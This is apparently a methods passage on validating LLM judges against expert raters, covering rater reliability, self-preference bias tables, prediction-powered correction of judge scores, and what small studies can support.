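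reliability of the average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater and k is the number of raters. If r is 0.5, three raters have a reliability of 3 × 0.5 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75.

| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The first few extra raters help most, especially when individual raters are unreliable. The formula assumes that the raters are equally reliable and make independent errors.

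Studies disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more raters or more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated ratings of toxic and offensive comments. Even with 1,000 comments, it took at least 25 raters per comment to show that one model came closer than another to the average human rating, and adding raters helped more than adding comments. Riley and colleagues found the opposite with professional translators. Rankings of translation systems were more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings per document on half as many documents.

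The two studies estimated different things. Riley and colleagues produced a ranking by average score, which benefits from new items because each one adds both a new case and a new rating. Homan and colleagues measured how close a model comes to people's view of each comment. This requires a good estimate of that view, and one person's rating is a poor estimate when people disagree. When Homan and colleagues instead counted how often one model beat the other, extra comments helped more. Riley and colleagues also used trained raters, and they caution that their advice may not apply to non-experts.

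A study of a model judge has to measure how much experts disagree, so it needs more than one expert rating per answer. A sensible plan is to get three ratings per answer and spend the rest of the budget on more answers.

However, ratings from the same person are not fully independent. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) analysed toxicity ratings in which the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When they accounted for this, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. If three surgeons each rate 200 answers, the 600 ratings reflect only three people's standards, and having them rate more answers would not show how a fourth surgeon would differ.

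### Testing for self-preference and credit for mention

An ordinary sample may contain few of the answers a judge is most likely to get wrong. A study of engagement with informed consent should therefore include four kinds of answers: those that name the principle and apply it, those that only name it, those that only apply it, and those that do neither. Each kind should come from both the judge's own model family and unrelated models. With 25 answers in each of these eight groups, the study would have 200 answers.

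Researchers can create some test answers by removing the phrase "informed consent" from an answer that applies the principle, or adding it to one that ignores the principle. The experts then rate both versions without knowing about the edit. If the judge's verdicts change across many such pairs and the experts' do not, the judge is responding to the phrase. Because the researchers chose how many answers of each kind to include, they should weight each kind by how common it is in practice before reporting an overall figure.

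They should also report agreement separately for answers from the judge's own model family and answers from unrelated models, since good overall agreement can hide serious self-preference. In the example below, the experts pass half of the answers in each group. The judge agrees with them on every answer from unrelated models, but passes 15 of the 25 answers from its own family that the experts failed.

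| Answers from | Number | Experts pass | Judge passes | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own family | 50 | 25 | 40 | 70% | 0.40 |
| Unrelated models | 150 | 75 | 75 | 100% | 1.00 |
| All models | 200 | 100 | 115 | 92.5% | 0.85 |

The judge passes 80% of its own family's answers and 50% of the others, although the experts saw no difference between the two groups. The overall kappa of 0.85, which many papers would call "almost perfect", doesn't reveal this bias, because a judge that wrongly passed 15 answers spread across all the models would have the same overall figures.

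Running a standard significance test on the judge's verdicts would make matters worse, because the judge's own model family would wrongly come out as better than the others, with a p-value of about 0.0002. Arawjo found in simulations that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system becomes statistically significant.

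The judge in the example might also pass AltRA-Test on the full set if the experts disagreed with each other more often than the judge disagreed with their final verdicts. The researchers should therefore run the test separately on answers from the judge's own model family, as Calderon and colleagues recommend for tasks that cover several domains. Each group would need about 100 answers or more, so the 200-answer design is large enough to compare the two families but not the eight smaller groups.

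*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* includes a simple comparison of its judge's scores with people's. The judge gave GPT models' outputs an average of 3.85, while people gave the same outputs 3.52. For Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge scored both families higher than people did, but the difference was larger for GPT, so GPT's lead over Claude grew from 0.12 points in the human scores to 0.29 in the judge's.

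### Correcting the judge's scores

Kim (2026) points out in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers usually set the experts' ratings aside once they have checked the judge. Those ratings can also correct the judge's scores. Suppose a judge passes 60% of 2,000 answers. Experts rate a random sample of 100 and pass 53, while the judge passes 61 of the same 100. The judge's pass rate on the sample is eight percentage points too high, so the corrected pass rate for all 2,000 is 52%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

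Subtracting the same amount from every model's score would not remove self-preference. In the earlier example, the judge's overall pass rate was 7.5 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7.5 points from each group's pass rate would leave the judge's own family at 72.5% and the other models at 42.5%, still 30 points apart. Correcting each group by its own error gives both a pass rate of 50%, the same as the experts gave them. The expert sample therefore has to include enough answers from every model the evaluator wants to compare.

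The number of expert ratings needed depends on how well the judge predicts them. Kim's formula gives it as:

n = N ÷ (1 + (N ÷ n* − 1) ÷ (1 − R²))

N is the number of answers the judge rates, n* is the number of expert ratings the study would need without a judge, and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's ratings and the experts'. If a study would need 200 expert ratings without a judge, and the judge rates 2,000 answers with an R² of 0.7, then 65 expert ratings give the same precision. At that R², adding more judge ratings can't bring the number of expert ratings below 60. At a correlation of 0.65, which is about the average correlation between one judge and one linguist in the translation study described earlier, R² is 0.42 and the study needs 121 expert ratings.

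Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using in this way if R² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if R² is below 0.2. An evaluator needs a pilot study to estimate R², and the estimate could be badly wrong if the pilot is small.

Uncorrected judge scores can produce misleading confidence intervals. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated how often one model beat another, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. When the judge was substantially biased, the 90% confidence intervals from its raw verdicts never contained the right value, while the corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

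The correction applies only to averages. It can't show which of the 2,000 answers the judge got wrong, so it is useful for comparing models but not for deciding whether a particular answer is safe to send to a patient. It also relies on the experts rating a random sample of the answers, so an evaluator who sent them only the difficult ones would have to adjust for that.

### Objections to using experts as the standard

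Experts may disagree for good reasons. One surgeon might give more weight than another to sparing the patient a second operation, and a judge that always sided with the majority would hide this difference. For such tasks, AltRA-Test has a stricter version in which a judge also fails if it makes the ratings noticeably more consistent than people's.

Researchers can also test a judge against separate groups of raters. Omar and colleagues did this with safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Four models passed against the raters as a whole, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx raters.

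Resnick and colleagues suggest measuring a judge's "rater equivalence", the smallest number of experts whose combined ratings predict other raters' opinions as well as the judge does. In one of their illustrations, a classifier has a rater equivalence of 1.96, so it does slightly worse than two people together. This measure is more informative than a pass or fail, but combining the panel's ratings poorly would make the judge look better than it is. They also argue that an error on a clear case can matter more than one on a borderline case, so a study should report separately how often the judge contradicts a unanimous panel.

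Mistakes that the experts and the judge share are harder to detect. The best protection is to include some answers with known faults, such as a wrong drug dose or a misquoted law, and see whether the experts and the judge catch them. This works only for faults the researchers thought to plant. Recruiting experts who trained in different places may expose other shared mistakes.

Experts are also expensive. If each rating takes ten minutes, three experts who each rate the same 200 answers need 100 hours in total. That expense is easier to justify for a judge that will mark thousands of medical answers than for one that will help choose between two drafts of a prompt.

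### What a smaller study can support

With only two experts, researchers can have both rate some answers and split the rest. In *iRULER* (2026), two English tutors both rated 24 essays and divided another 72 between them. This produced expert scores for 96 essays from 120 ratings, instead of the 192 needed for both tutors to rate every essay. Researchers can compare the judge's scores with an expert's on all 96 essays, but they can estimate how well the tutors agree from only 24.

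If there is only one expert, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting less qualified people and testing whether they or the judge come closer to the expert's ratings. If the judge comes closer, that can justify using it instead of those people, but not instead of the expert. The test also depends on the expert being right.

With a small study, it is easier to show that a judge is bad than that it is good. Suppose experts fail 20 answers from models in the judge's own family and 20 from unrelated models, but the judge passes 12 of the first group and only two of the second. A difference that large would occur by chance in only about one in 450 studies, so 40 answers are enough to show that the judge is more lenient with its own family. By contrast, a judge that matches an expert on 27 of 30 answers has an agreement rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval is 74% to 97%.

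A few dozen expert ratings can also correct a judge's average score, as long as the evaluator reports the wide interval that comes with such a small sample. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 expert ratings.
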